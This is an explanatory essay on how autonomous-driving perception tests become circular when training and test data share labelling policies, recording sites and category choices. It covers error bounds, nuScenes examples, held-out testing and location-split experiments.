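# Circularity when the same data defines and checks perception behavior

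## How recorded data comes to stand in for a specification of perception

A perception component is software that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings. A typical example is the pedestrian detector in a car with automatic emergency braking. It takes camera images, often combined with radar or lidar readings (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), and reports something like "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Other software then decides whether to brake. Engineers usually build such a detector by machine learning. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the marks.

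To test the detector, the engineers run it on more marked images and count how often its output agrees with the marks. These images tend to come from the same project as the training images, recorded by the same cars in the same districts and marked by annotators following the same instructions. If the instructions leave out people in wheelchairs, the detector does not learn to report them, and the test does not count missing them as an error. A check is circular when it shares a source with the thing it checks, so that an error in that source cannot show up in the result.

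The component's intended behavior is what ultimately matters. It covers what the component should report in every situation it may meet, whether or not anyone has written that down or recorded it. For most safety-critical software, someone writes down the intended behavior.

### Requirements first, tests second

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, was first published in November 2011 and assumes this order of work. Developers list the hazards a system could cause, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals step by step into hardware and software requirements. Engineers draw the process as a V, with the left arm going from the safety goals through increasingly detailed specifications down to the code, and the right arm going back up through tests. Each test compares the product with the specification at the same level on the left.

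Verification checks whether a product matches its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was what people wanted. A product can pass verification and fail validation. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) describes an example from a 2009 German court decision. An airbag's designers had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired, and the car crashed. The software had done what its specification required, but the specification wrongly equated an accident with acceleration. Because the definition was written in the specification, an investigator could find it and object to it.

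### Why "pedestrian" resists a complete definition

Object recognition has no complete specification, Spanfelner and colleagues argue, because nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes. Developers instead choose some distinguishing features, collect labeled samples, and use an optimization procedure to generalize from them. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result an underspecified model. Even a database of thousands of hours of driving covers a very small part of all possible situations, and it specifies nothing for images outside it. Because the samples are the only source of acceptance criteria, passing a test shows that the model complies with the samples, but not that it meets the safety goal on the road. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted to shift the emphasis of testing from verification to validation, with tests extensive enough to show statistically that violations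 of the safety goal are acceptably rare.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" "Pedestrian" is a human category, and people understand such categories partly through rules and partly through examples. A rule like "an upright figure on two legs" includes a shop-window dummy and excludes someone who has fallen over.

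Salay and Czarnecki reject the view that the training set is the specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is a finite list with no guarantee that it represents the rest. It may contain few of the dangerous cases, because those are often rare, and it may become less representative as road conditions change over the years. Training also does not amount to verification. The trained model is correct with respect to the training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so its agreement with that set is not independent evidence that it is correct.

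Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262 remains usable without a specification. The standard lists 83 software methods, including code inspection and the derivation of test cases from requirements. For each of the standard's four risk levels, they gave a verification or testing method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then calculated the usable methods' share of the total weight. Without a specification, but with a model whose workings people can read, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable by weight. With a specification but an unreadable model, the shares are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A pedestrian detector built on a neural network normally has neither a specification nor a readable model. Any method that still works for such a detector counts as usable in both calculations,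 so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing remains. The figures depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of which methods still apply, and they concern the standard as it then stood. Newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 address learned components directly.

People can still write part of a specification. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, list requirements for a pedestrian recognition function. It must classify pedestrians of a given width and height in pixels, detect them when a given percentage of the body is hidden, and keep missed and false detections per frame below set rates. But one requirement depends on the dataset itself, because it limits how many pixels the detection may deviate from the "ground truth", the common name for the answers stored with the dataset. *Logically Sound Arguments for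 the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) also relies on stored answers when it defines a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the pedestrian's labelled box. The definition is exact, but whoever drew the labelled box decided who counts as a pedestrian and where that person's body ends.

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) proposed formally treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers would decide in advance what the test data should consist of, based on the operating conditions. They observe that the common practice is to collect one dataset and split it into training and test data.

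### From the route to the score

A dataset's reference labels are its stored answers, and its labelling policy is the set of rules for which objects annotators mark, how they mark them, and which category they assign. A held-out test set consists of recorded examples that the developers use only for scoring, not for training. Most of the decisions made between the first plan and the final score apply to both training and test data.

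Data requirements can create some gaps before anyone drives. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents an emergency braking system for pedestrians, with one list of requirements for the data that train and test its recognition component. The list requires every sample with pedestrians to contain exactly one. This excludes two people crossing together from both the training and test images, so no score on these images can measure how the component handles that case.

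The remaining steps are easiest to follow in a real dataset. nuScenes is a public collection of driving data that the company nuTonomy released in full in 2019. In the paper *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe how they made the dataset.

The team drove in two districts of Boston and three of Singapore, and chose routes for variety in surroundings, weather and time of day. These choices determine which streets, clothes and crossing habits can appear in both the training and test data.

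Two small electric cars of the same model recorded the data. Each carried the same sensors: six cameras, five radars and a lidar with a range of up to 70 metres. The training and test images therefore have the same viewpoint and blind spots.

From 15 hours of driving, the team picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds by hand, about five and a half hours in all. They looked for dense traffic, jaywalkers, rare objects such as ambulances, and situations that might be hard for an automated car. This makes the test harder than a random sample would, but it also means that one group's idea of what is interesting determines both the data that defines the behavior and the data that checks it. In newer industrial pipelines, software does much of the selection. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes automated selection with models that process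 images and text together.

Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around every object in 23 categories that had at least one lidar or radar point on it. A person whom both sensors missed gets no box, even if the camera shows them clearly. The detector is therefore trained to treat that person as background, and it isn't penalized in the test for missing them.

Labelling policies differ on points that matter for safety. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has its annotators draw boxes in camera images around only the visible parts of a person. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot, including people who walk or run. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling rules for driving. The interviews revealed uncertainty over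 whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, and one participant considered unambiguous rules impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". Another said that such rules are mostly written ad hoc while the data come in. The researchers chose interviewees for their experience, so the study can't be used to estimate how common each problem is. It does show that labelling rules, the closest thing to a specification of "pedestrian", can still be unfinished when labelling begins.

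After labelling, someone decides which categories a task includes. For the nuScenes detection task, the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one class, "pedestrian", and drops wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices. It explains that the team merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. *data card nuScenes* lists 503 labels for wheelchairs, 1,072 for strollers and 395 for personal mobility, all under "human.pedestrian". Annotators had marked these road users, but the task excludes them for statistical reasons, so a detector trained for it does not learn to detect them and its score does not measure whether it can.

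The developers divide the scenes into a training part, a validation part for tuning, and a test part. In nuScenes, all three have the same distribution of country, rain and night. This allows a fair comparison between competing methods, but it also makes the test data resemble the training data more closely than data from a new city would. Kuwajima and colleagues write that, in general, the test data come from the same source as the training data, and how either relates to the data the system will meet in operation is unknown, or developers silently assume that they are similar.

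The test's rules also affect how training data is prepared. nuScenes does not label bicycles in bicycle racks individually, and its scoring ignores the racks. The nuScenes team therefore deleted all lidar points inside racks from the data used to train PointPillars, a lidar-only detector.

The scoring program pairs the detector's reports with the reference labels. Precision is the share of reports that match a label, and recall is the share of labels that a report matches. Average precision combines the two by averaging precision over a range of recall levels. Caesar and colleagues count a match when an object's reported centre lies within a set distance of its labelled centre, measured along the ground, and they average the results over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They rejected the more common measure, the overlap between the boxes, because a small shift in position leaves a narrow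 object like a pedestrian with no overlap. On the same outputs, PointPillars' average precision for pedestrians rises from 49.9% at half a metre to 66.8% at four metres. Choosing the distance is a decision about intended behavior, and here the benchmark's designers made it.

Perception tests can use scenario libraries and simulators as well as recorded drives. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) organizes the field around four things a test needs: a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference, which is knowledge of the ideal result. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, and a scenario library stores such traffic situations for use as test cases. A simulator generates the situation by computer, along with the sensor images if required. It provides the reference without extra work, because the position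 of a pedestrian, for example, is already set in the program. Some simulators run on a graphics engine with hand-built worlds. Others are learned simulators, whose images or traffic behavior come from a model trained on recordings, so the same data can again both define and check perception behavior.

### What the circularity claim says

Burton and colleagues write the ideal for a perception component as M(i) = T(i) for every possible input i, where M is the trained model and T is "the specification (or ground truth)". For a learned pedestrian detector, the specification and the ground truth are different things. Let T(i) stand for the intended behavior alone, and L(i) for the label that the labelling policy produces. The test measures how often M agrees with L on the held-out examples, but people want to know whether M agrees with T on every input in the operational design domain, which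 is the set of roads, weather and speeds the system is meant for.

That difference can conceal an error in two ways. First, L may differ from T in the same way in the training and test data, as when a policy leaves out people in wheelchairs. The detector then scores well by repeating the mistake, while correctly reporting a wheelchair user would gain it nothing and might be counted as a false alarm. Second, a kind of input may be missing from both parts, so the detector's handling of it cannot affect the score. A good score is therefore no evidence against an error that entered through a source common to training and test data. This applies to each shared source separately, and it does not imply that the detector actually has the error.

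Held-out testing still reveals errors that training and test data do not share, and memorization is the clearest example. Neural networks easily fit even randomly assigned labels, as Kuwajima and colleagues note, so a low error on the training set proves little. A network that had only stored its training examples would score far worse on held-out ones. Careless mistakes by individual annotators also tend to lower the score, because the detector cannot predict them. Statistical theory can bound the gap between a held-out score and the true success rate, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution.

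Averaging can also hide faults, but further tests on the existing data can reveal them. According to the counts in *data card nuScenes*, children make up 2,066 of the roughly 220,000 labels in the merged pedestrian class, just under 1%. A detector that missed every child could still find 99% of the labelled pedestrians, but scoring the children separately would reveal the failure. Burton and colleagues found a subtler fault in a small network they trained on CityPersons, a set of street images. When they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich, ten internal features that had responded to the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases responded in only 5 to 25%. They conclude that a test score does not necessarily reveal such undue focus on the lower body. Their experiment used altered images from the dataset itself, so existing recordings can be used to test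 more than the standard score measures. Neither separate scoring nor masking can test the detection of road users whom nobody recorded or labelled.

How much training and test data have in common also varies, and some recent practice has made the two more separate. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now train on huge collections that software has labelled automatically, and evaluate on small sets that people have curated and checked, with rare situations deliberately included. When different teams make the two, a mistake by the automatic labeller can show up as a disagreement with the human labels. But the test set still has to use categories that the detector can output, and if both teams leave wheelchair users out of "pedestrian", collecting the data separately won't expose the omission.

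## What a held-out test score can and cannot show

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the difference between a detector's error rate on a held-out test set and its error rate on the road. It also shows that a larger test set reduces only one part of that difference.

### An upper limit on the difference

To keep the calculation simple, let an input be one region of a camera image, and let the only question be whether it contains a pedestrian. Let f be the detector's answer, g the answer that the labelling policy produces, and f* the intended answer. (These correspond to M, L and T above, in letters more common in learning theory.) *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes implemented, specified and intended behavior, and warns that each can deviate from the others.

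Let D be the distribution the data came from, and W the distribution of inputs the detector meets in use. A held-out test estimates P_D(f≠g), the probability that the detector f and the policy g disagree on an input from D. P_W(f≠f*) is the probability that the detector differs from the correct answer f* on an input from W.

The labels account for part of the difference. If f differs from f* on some input, then f differs from g there or g differs from f*, because otherwise all three would agree. So P_D(f≠f*) is at most P_D(f≠g) + P_D(g≠f*). Swapping f* and g gives the limit in the other direction. Correcting every label would therefore change the error rate by at most P_D(g≠f*), the share of recorded inputs on which the policy gives the wrong answer. This share is the labelling gap.

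The rest comes from the move from D to W. The total variation between two distributions, TV(P_W, P_D), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If 3% of the inputs in use are of a kind that the collection could never have produced, and the other 97% follow the same distribution as the recordings, the total variation is 3%. The inputs on which the detector is wrong form one such set, so the error rates in D and W differ by at most TV(P_W, P_D). Call this the distribution gap. Adding the two gaps gives the bound:

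|P_W(f≠f*) − P_D(f≠g)| ≤ P_D(g≠f*) + TV(P_W, P_D)

Testers also have to estimate P_D(f≠g) from the rate of disagreement on n examples, which varies by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate lies within sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.43 percentage points.

Suppose a detector disagrees with the labels on 2% of those 100,000 examples, the labelling gap is 1%, and the distribution gap is 3%. The error rate in use could then be as high as 6.43%. With a million examples, the sampling error falls to 0.14 points and the limit to 6.14%. More data from the same source, labelled under the same policy, cannot bring the limit below 6%.

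Hoeffding's formula assumes that the examples are independent and that the developers fixed the detector before they looked at the test set. Driving data often violate the first assumption. Abrecht and colleagues warn that nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in different parts of a dataset, and that recordings from the same area of a city may be dependent even if no image recurs. If a test set has 100 images from each of 1,000 scenes, and the images within each scene are nearly identical, the effective sample size is about 1,000 rather than 100,000, and the sampling error is 4.3 points instead of 0.43. Developers weaken the second assumption when they score successive versions on the same test set and keep the best. According to Abrecht and colleagues, this need not lead them to choose the wrong model, but it can make the score unreliable.

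Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a one-sided version of the bound that counts the distribution gap twice. They expected labelling rules to differ little in practice, and they concentrated on the distributions. That was reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter trained on one group of users and applied to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is. It is less reasonable for pedestrian detection, where the labelling rule itself is in doubt.

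Ben-David and colleagues point out two drawbacks of total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and it is often far too strict. A new camera with slightly different colors could make every image distinguishable from the old ones, which would push the total variation close to 1 even if the detector worked as well as before. They therefore replaced it with a narrower measure that compares the distributions only on the sets of inputs where two models of the kind under study could disagree. Engineers can approximate this measure without labels by training a classifier to tell the old recordings from the new ones, with a higher error rate indicating that the two are more alike.

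But the improved bound contains another term, λ, the combined error of the model that does best on both distributions together. Calculating λ requires the correct answers in the world of use. If the training labels come from g and the correct answers from f*, the labelling gap becomes part of λ, and unlabelled recordings cannot reveal it. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound for trained models, with separate terms for "posterior drift" (a difference between labelling rules) and "covariate shift" (a difference between input distributions), neither of which includes the number of training examples.

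The bound holds for any detector, including one written by hand without seeing the data, but training makes the bad case more likely. If a detector reproduced the policy perfectly, with f = g everywhere, its measured error would be zero and its true error on the recorded distribution would equal the labelling gap. Training pushes a detector toward this result. Nothing in particular would make a handwritten detector repeat the policy's mistakes, so it would sometimes disagree with the labels on those inputs, and someone investigating the disagreements could discover that the labels were wrong.

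### Two worlds with the same dataset

Developers can't add the two gaps to the reported error, because they can't calculate them from the dataset. Suppose that in two worlds the same cars record the same streets, and annotators follow a policy of leaving people in wheelchairs unmarked, so the datasets are identical. In one world, the developers have assigned wheelchair users to another component, so the policy is right and the labelling gap is zero. In the other, they intend this detector to report wheelchair users, and the policy is wrong on 2% of inputs.

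Both worlds produce the same images and labels with the same probability, so any calculation that uses only the dataset gives the same result in both, even though the correct results are 0% and 2%. An estimate of 1% is one percentage point off in each world, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it would also be equally likely in both worlds.

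The same construction works for the distribution gap. The two worlds are identical until the recording drives end. After that, traffic stays the same in one world, while a new kind of vehicle comes onto the market in the other. Abrecht and colleagues give electric scooters as a real example. Nobody foresaw them, many detection datasets lack them, and a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

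Unlabelled recordings from actual use reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered a tester who knows exactly the labelled source distribution and which inputs occur in use, but not the correct labels for those inputs. They proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, the tester can determine its accuracy in use only if further assumptions uniquely determine the correct labels.

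In their illustration, two classes have measurements that follow overlapping bell curves, and the mix of measurements changes between source and use. The classes may have become more or less common while each still produces the same distribution of measurements. Alternatively, some measurements may have become more or less common while the probability of each class given a measurement stays the same. Both explanations fit everything the tester knows, but they generally imply different error rates for the same classifier.

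Garg and colleagues nevertheless built an estimator that works well on many public benchmarks. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source examples below it equals the error rate on those examples. It then predicts the error rate in use as the share of new examples below that threshold. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also state that the method must fail under some kinds of change. It would plausibly fail on omitted road users, because a detector trained to treat them as background may do so with high confidence, and the estimator would then count those answers as correct.

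Research on label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data, has the same problem. Suppose that 60% of the examples with a certain appearance have the label "pedestrian". Perhaps 60% really are pedestrians and the labels are correct, or perhaps all of them are and annotators missed 40%. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) states more generally that different combinations of true probabilities and error rates can produce the same observed labels, so the labels alone are not enough to determine either.

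In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) compared the error rates of a model trained on noisy labels and one trained on clean labels. They allowed the probability of a wrong label to depend on both the input and its true class, which is realistic because annotators mislabel blurred images more often than sharp ones. Their upper bound on the difference in error rate has one part that vanishes as the sample grows and another, proportional to the noise level, that remains. They also proved that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid an error proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

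The impossibility proof assumes that at every input, the probabilities of a wrong label for the two true classes add up to less than one, so the labels always carry some information about the true class. A labeling policy that always leaves out wheelchair users violates this assumption because every label for them is wrong. It is therefore a harder case than the one proved impossible.

Several annotators labeling the same image can correct one another's slips. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that for a task with C classes, a learner needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels per example to identify the true ones without further assumptions, or three for a yes-or-no question. But if all the annotators follow instructions that exclude wheelchair users, their labels will agree and still differ from the intended answer.

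### How a better detector can get a lower score

A labelling gap can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the policy labels 900 of them. Detector A finds 882 of the labelled pedestrians and 10 of the unlabelled ones. Detector B finds 864 of the labelled pedestrians and 80 of the unlabelled ones. For simplicity, assume neither detector reports a pedestrian where there is none.

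| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pedestrians found, of 900 | 882 | 864 |
| Unlabelled pedestrians found, of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Measured recall | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| True recall | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| Measured precision | 98.9% | 91.5% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

B misses 56 people and A misses 108, but A has the better measured recall. A also has the better measured precision, because the scoring program counts B's 80 extra finds as false alarms. Developers who choose by score will install A, which misses almost twice as many people. If they choose this way for every new version, they will keep selecting against the ability to find the people the policy omits.

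Among these 1,000 pedestrians, the labelling gap is 10%. A disagrees with the labels 28 times (18 misses and 10 supposed false alarms), or 2.8%, and its true error rate is 10.8%. B disagrees 116 times, or 11.6%, and its true error rate is 5.6%. The score understates A's error rate by eight points and overstates B's by six, both within the ten points that the bound allows.

When scoring, a benchmark could ignore reports in places where the labels are known to be incomplete. This would remove B's false alarms, but A would still have higher recall, because finding an unlabelled pedestrian would not count toward it.

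Small labelling gaps affect the comparison between detectors less. Correcting one wrong label in a yes-or-no task can remove an error from one detector and add one to the other, which changes the difference between them by two errors. So if the rates at which two detectors disagree with the labels differ by more than twice the labelling gap, their order on the recorded distribution is certain, apart from sampling error. In the example, the rates differ by 8.8 points and twice the gap is 20 points, so the measured order could be wrong. The estimate of the labelling gap has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from new annotators working under different instructions.

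### A precedent from software testing

Software engineers met a similar problem when they began to generate programs automatically. In model-based testing, an engineer writes an explicit model of how a program should behave, and a tool derives test cases from it, each with an input and the expected output. Another tool can generate the program from such a model, so engineers may be tempted to generate both the program and its tests from one model.

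Pretschner and Philipps (2005) argue in *Methodological Issues in Model-Based Testing* that testing needs redundancy because it compares intended behavior with actual behavior. If the program and its tests both come from one model, the program is in a sense "tested against itself". A mistake in the model appears in both the program and the expected outputs, so the test passes. Such a test can still reveal a faulty code generator or wrong assumptions about the program's hardware and operating system.

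Pretschner and Philipps compare this arrangement with three others. An engineer can extract the model from the finished program, but that restores no redundancy. Someone can write a model solely for testing, while programmers work from a separate specification. How much redundancy this gives depends on how closely the two groups work together. Pretschner and Philipps mention the car industry, where a manufacturer wants to check parts that a supplier has built. A project can also maintain two distinct models, one for development and one for tests. They consider this the best arrangement in principle and the most expensive, and they note that nobody had yet verified its advantages empirically.

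In perception, the labelled dataset corresponds to the common model and the training procedure to the code generator, so a held-out test checks the training procedure. This check is more useful than it would be for ordinary software, because a code generator follows fixed rules, while a neural network can fail to generalize in ways that nobody can predict from its training data. The held-out examples are also new to the detector, which provides some of the redundancy that Pretschner and Philipps ask for. However, the training and test data still share a labelling policy and a choice of recording sites. Labels from an earlier version of the same detector resemble a model extracted from the finished program, since the new version can score well by repeating the old one's mistakes.

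### The dispute over calibrated climate models

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether data that helped to build a theory can also support it. The question has practical importance in climate science, where models contain quantities that physics does not determine well, such as how much aerosols (small particles in the air) affect the Earth's radiation balance. Researchers often calibrate such a quantity by choosing the value that makes the model best reproduce past temperatures. Some climate scientists consider it circular to then cite those temperatures as evidence for the model.

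The philosopher John Worrall argues that only "use-novel" data, meaning data not used to set a theory's adjustable quantities, can support the theory as a whole. In his view, data used for calibration can only support one setting of those quantities over another.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject the rule against using the same data to calibrate and confirm a model. On the Bayesian account of evidence, data favor one model over another if the first makes them more probable. For a model with adjustable quantities, that probability is an average over all settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before the data were considered. The same data can therefore show which setting is best and which model is better.

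Steele and Werndl find this pattern in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, which compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. The versions that best matched the temperature record all included natural influences, so the record supported the first group of models. It also narrowed the range of likely strengths for the aerosol effect.

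The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives a simpler counterexample to the strict rule, which it credits to the philosopher Colin Howson. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The draws strongly support this conclusion, even though it was built from them.

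So using the same data for two purposes is not always a fault. But the urn example works because the draws come from the right urn and the observer records the colors correctly. Suppose the observer always records dark blue tickets as black. Checking the conclusion against a held-out half of the draws would then confirm the wrong share of black tickets. A held-out test of a detector has the same weakness when the labelling policy is wrong.

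Steele and Werndl separate the two problems in a similar way. Some climate scientists doubt that past temperatures are much use for predicting a future climate unlike any on record. If they are right, the past data are irrelevant to the forecast, and reserving some of them for a separate check does not make them relevant. Likewise, keeping test examples out of a detector's training cannot make recordings from Boston and Singapore relevant to snow-covered villages.

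Steele and Werndl (2016) give new data a larger role in a later article, *Model-Selection Theory*. They discuss cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to all but one or a few data points and measures how well it predicts the points left out. This protects against overfitting, where a model follows accidental details of the data. In their worked example, a model with an extra adjustable parameter fits all six data points better than a simpler model, but the simpler one predicts omitted points better. Here the omitted data must be new to the model, as Worrall's view would suggest. Steele and Werndl add that the theory behind such methods is defensible only to the extent that existing and future data are independent and come from the same distribution. In terms of the error bound, the distribution gap has to be close to zero.

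They also describe the philosopher Deborah Mayo's view that the important question is how severely the data test a claim. This view fits held-out testing better than a ban on using data twice does. A held-out set tests severely for memorization, but it doesn't test whether the labelling policy matches the intended behavior, because the detector would get the same score whether or not the policy matched.

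### What the defence of held-out testing achieves

Defenders of held-out testing can answer that a score is valid for the population and labels the testers declare. If the testers claim only that the detector agrees with this policy on recordings of this kind, then D is the declared world of use and g is the intended behavior. Both gaps are zero by definition, leaving only sampling error. The claim is true, others can check it, and it allows a fair comparison of methods for a clearly stated task.

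A bad score can be strong evidence even for the wider claim about the road. If a detector disagrees with the labels on 30% of 100,000 independent examples, and the two gaps together are no larger than 4%, its error rate in use is more than 25%. A good score is much weaker support for a strict safety claim. If a safety case requires an error rate below 0.01%, a labelling gap of 0.1% is ten times that limit, so even a perfect score cannot by itself show that the detector meets the requirement.

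Label errors can also be harmless. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels if the probability of a wrong label depends on the input but not on its true class, and is less than half at every input. Under a broader range of label errors, the noisy labels still rank inputs correctly by how likely they are to belong to the class. Errors on blurred images may meet such conditions when annotators mistake each class for the other. A rule that excludes a whole group of people doesn't meet them, because it makes every label for that group wrong.

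Reweighting existing recordings can correct part of the distribution gap. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of daytime inputs and 5% of night-time inputs, and 10% of the test set comes from the night. The overall error is 1.4%. If 40% of driving in actual use happens at night, giving the night images more weight produces the correct figure of 2.6%. Garg and colleagues describe the general conditions for such reweighting to work: every kind of input that occurs in use must also occur in the source data, and the relation between inputs and correct labels must stay the same. If the collectors never recorded a kind of input, there are no examples to weight, and estimating how much of it is missing requires other methods.

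The defence is strongest when developers declare the population and the labels before they collect any data. Kuwajima and colleagues take this approach in their proposal to treat test data as the requirements specification. In their example, one table sets the test data at 40% clear days, 30% clear nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Other tables set the required performance for each condition, such as recognizing 90% of pedestrians on a clear day and 85% on a clear night. The developers and their customer agree on the test data at the start, so someone who thinks 10% is too little for rainy nights can object before the first drive. They later compare the test data with data from operation, which can reveal a change in the mix.

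Such tables remain coarse. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an operational design domain in arbitrary detail, because the possible combinations of lighting, clothing, textures and positions are practically infinite. They recommend recording under varied real conditions so that the unspecified details vary at random. So although 10% of the images must show rainy nights, the collectors' routes and schedules determine which people appear in them.

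The declaration also has to say what counts as a pedestrian. If a customer and a supplier agree on test data without wheelchair users, a detector that misses wheelchair users can pass, much as the airbag in the German court case did what its specification required. Whether anyone can find the mistake depends on what the customer and supplier wrote down. The nuScenes team published its rule excluding wheelchairs from the detection task, so readers can object to it. If the only definition of "pedestrian" is whatever the annotators marked, readers can't tell from the labels whether somebody left out wheelchair users on purpose or nobody thought of them.

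## Experiments that remove overlap between training and test drives

The error bound does not give the size of the gaps for any real system. Researchers can measure part of these gaps by removing one thing that the training and test data share and checking how far the score falls. Shared locations are the easiest to remove, because driving datasets usually store the car's position for every recording. Researchers can therefore split existing recordings by street instead of by drive, without collecting or labelling new data.

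### The same streets in both parts

In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) removed the overlap between training and test drives for online mapping. In this task, a model uses current sensor readings to draw a small map of the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car. The aim is to drive without a stored map.

The nuScenes team had divided its recordings by time, which prevents the same vehicle in the same position from appearing in both training and test images. But the recording cars kept returning to an area of about 5 square kilometres, so the same roads appeared in both. Lilja and colleagues found that 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. They split the data by location instead, keeping a similar mix of neighbourhoods, weather and times of day in each part,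 and reduced both figures to about 1%.

The experiments use mean average precision (mAP), which counts a predicted line as correct if it lies close enough to a labelled line of the same type, and averages the results over three distance limits (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and over the types of line. MapTRv2, a leading camera-based method, scored 72.7 out of 100 on the original split and 26.2 on the new one. An example from a related method, MapTR, suggests why. When trained on the original split, it drew a branch to a parallel road that did not appear in any of its camera images, but it no longer drew the branch when trained on the new split.

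Lilja and colleagues also tested whether training on more frames from the same drives helps. Mapping methods usually train on only some of the nuScenes frames. The researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many, with about the same number of training steps. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames apparently let the model memorize more detail about streets that reappear in the original test, but taught it very little about other streets.

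The effect is smaller in Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities that covers more than three times the area of nuScenes. In the original split, 45% of validation samples and 42% of test samples lay close to a training sample. MapTRv2's score fell from 65.3 to 55.2 when the overlap was removed. Lilja and colleagues conclude that nuScenes is too small to train current mapping methods.

The methods ranked in largely the same order on the new splits, so the old scores were still of some use for choosing between them. Some conclusions about model design did not hold, however. Teaching MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original split, but it brought no significant gain on the new nuScenes split.

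Researchers can also train and test models in different cities. *CityGen* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models are trained on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested on all the Boston scenes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites earlier work in which driving errors and collisions rose substantially when models moved to a new city. Testing in a new city keeps models from relying on remembered streets, but it also changes the traffic, which drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. A lower score then reflects both the unfamiliar streets and the different traffic. Lilja and colleagues' split within cities better isolates the effect of place, although each version of a model was tested on a different set of scenes, and one set may have been harder.

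### Good driving scores without cameras

A map is only an intermediate product. Many recent systems are end-to-end planners, in which a single network takes in sensor data and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Perception happens inside the network, and testers often score only the path. A good score seems to imply that the network has detected the road and other road users.

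Experiments on nuScenes undermined that inference. Planners were usually scored by the average distance between their planned path and the path the human driver had taken. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's speed and past path but no camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners with perception, and its average error was about 20% lower.

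The past path came from a human driver, so it might have revealed part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD, a camera-based planner that also received the vehicle's status. Both had a collision rate of 0.37%.

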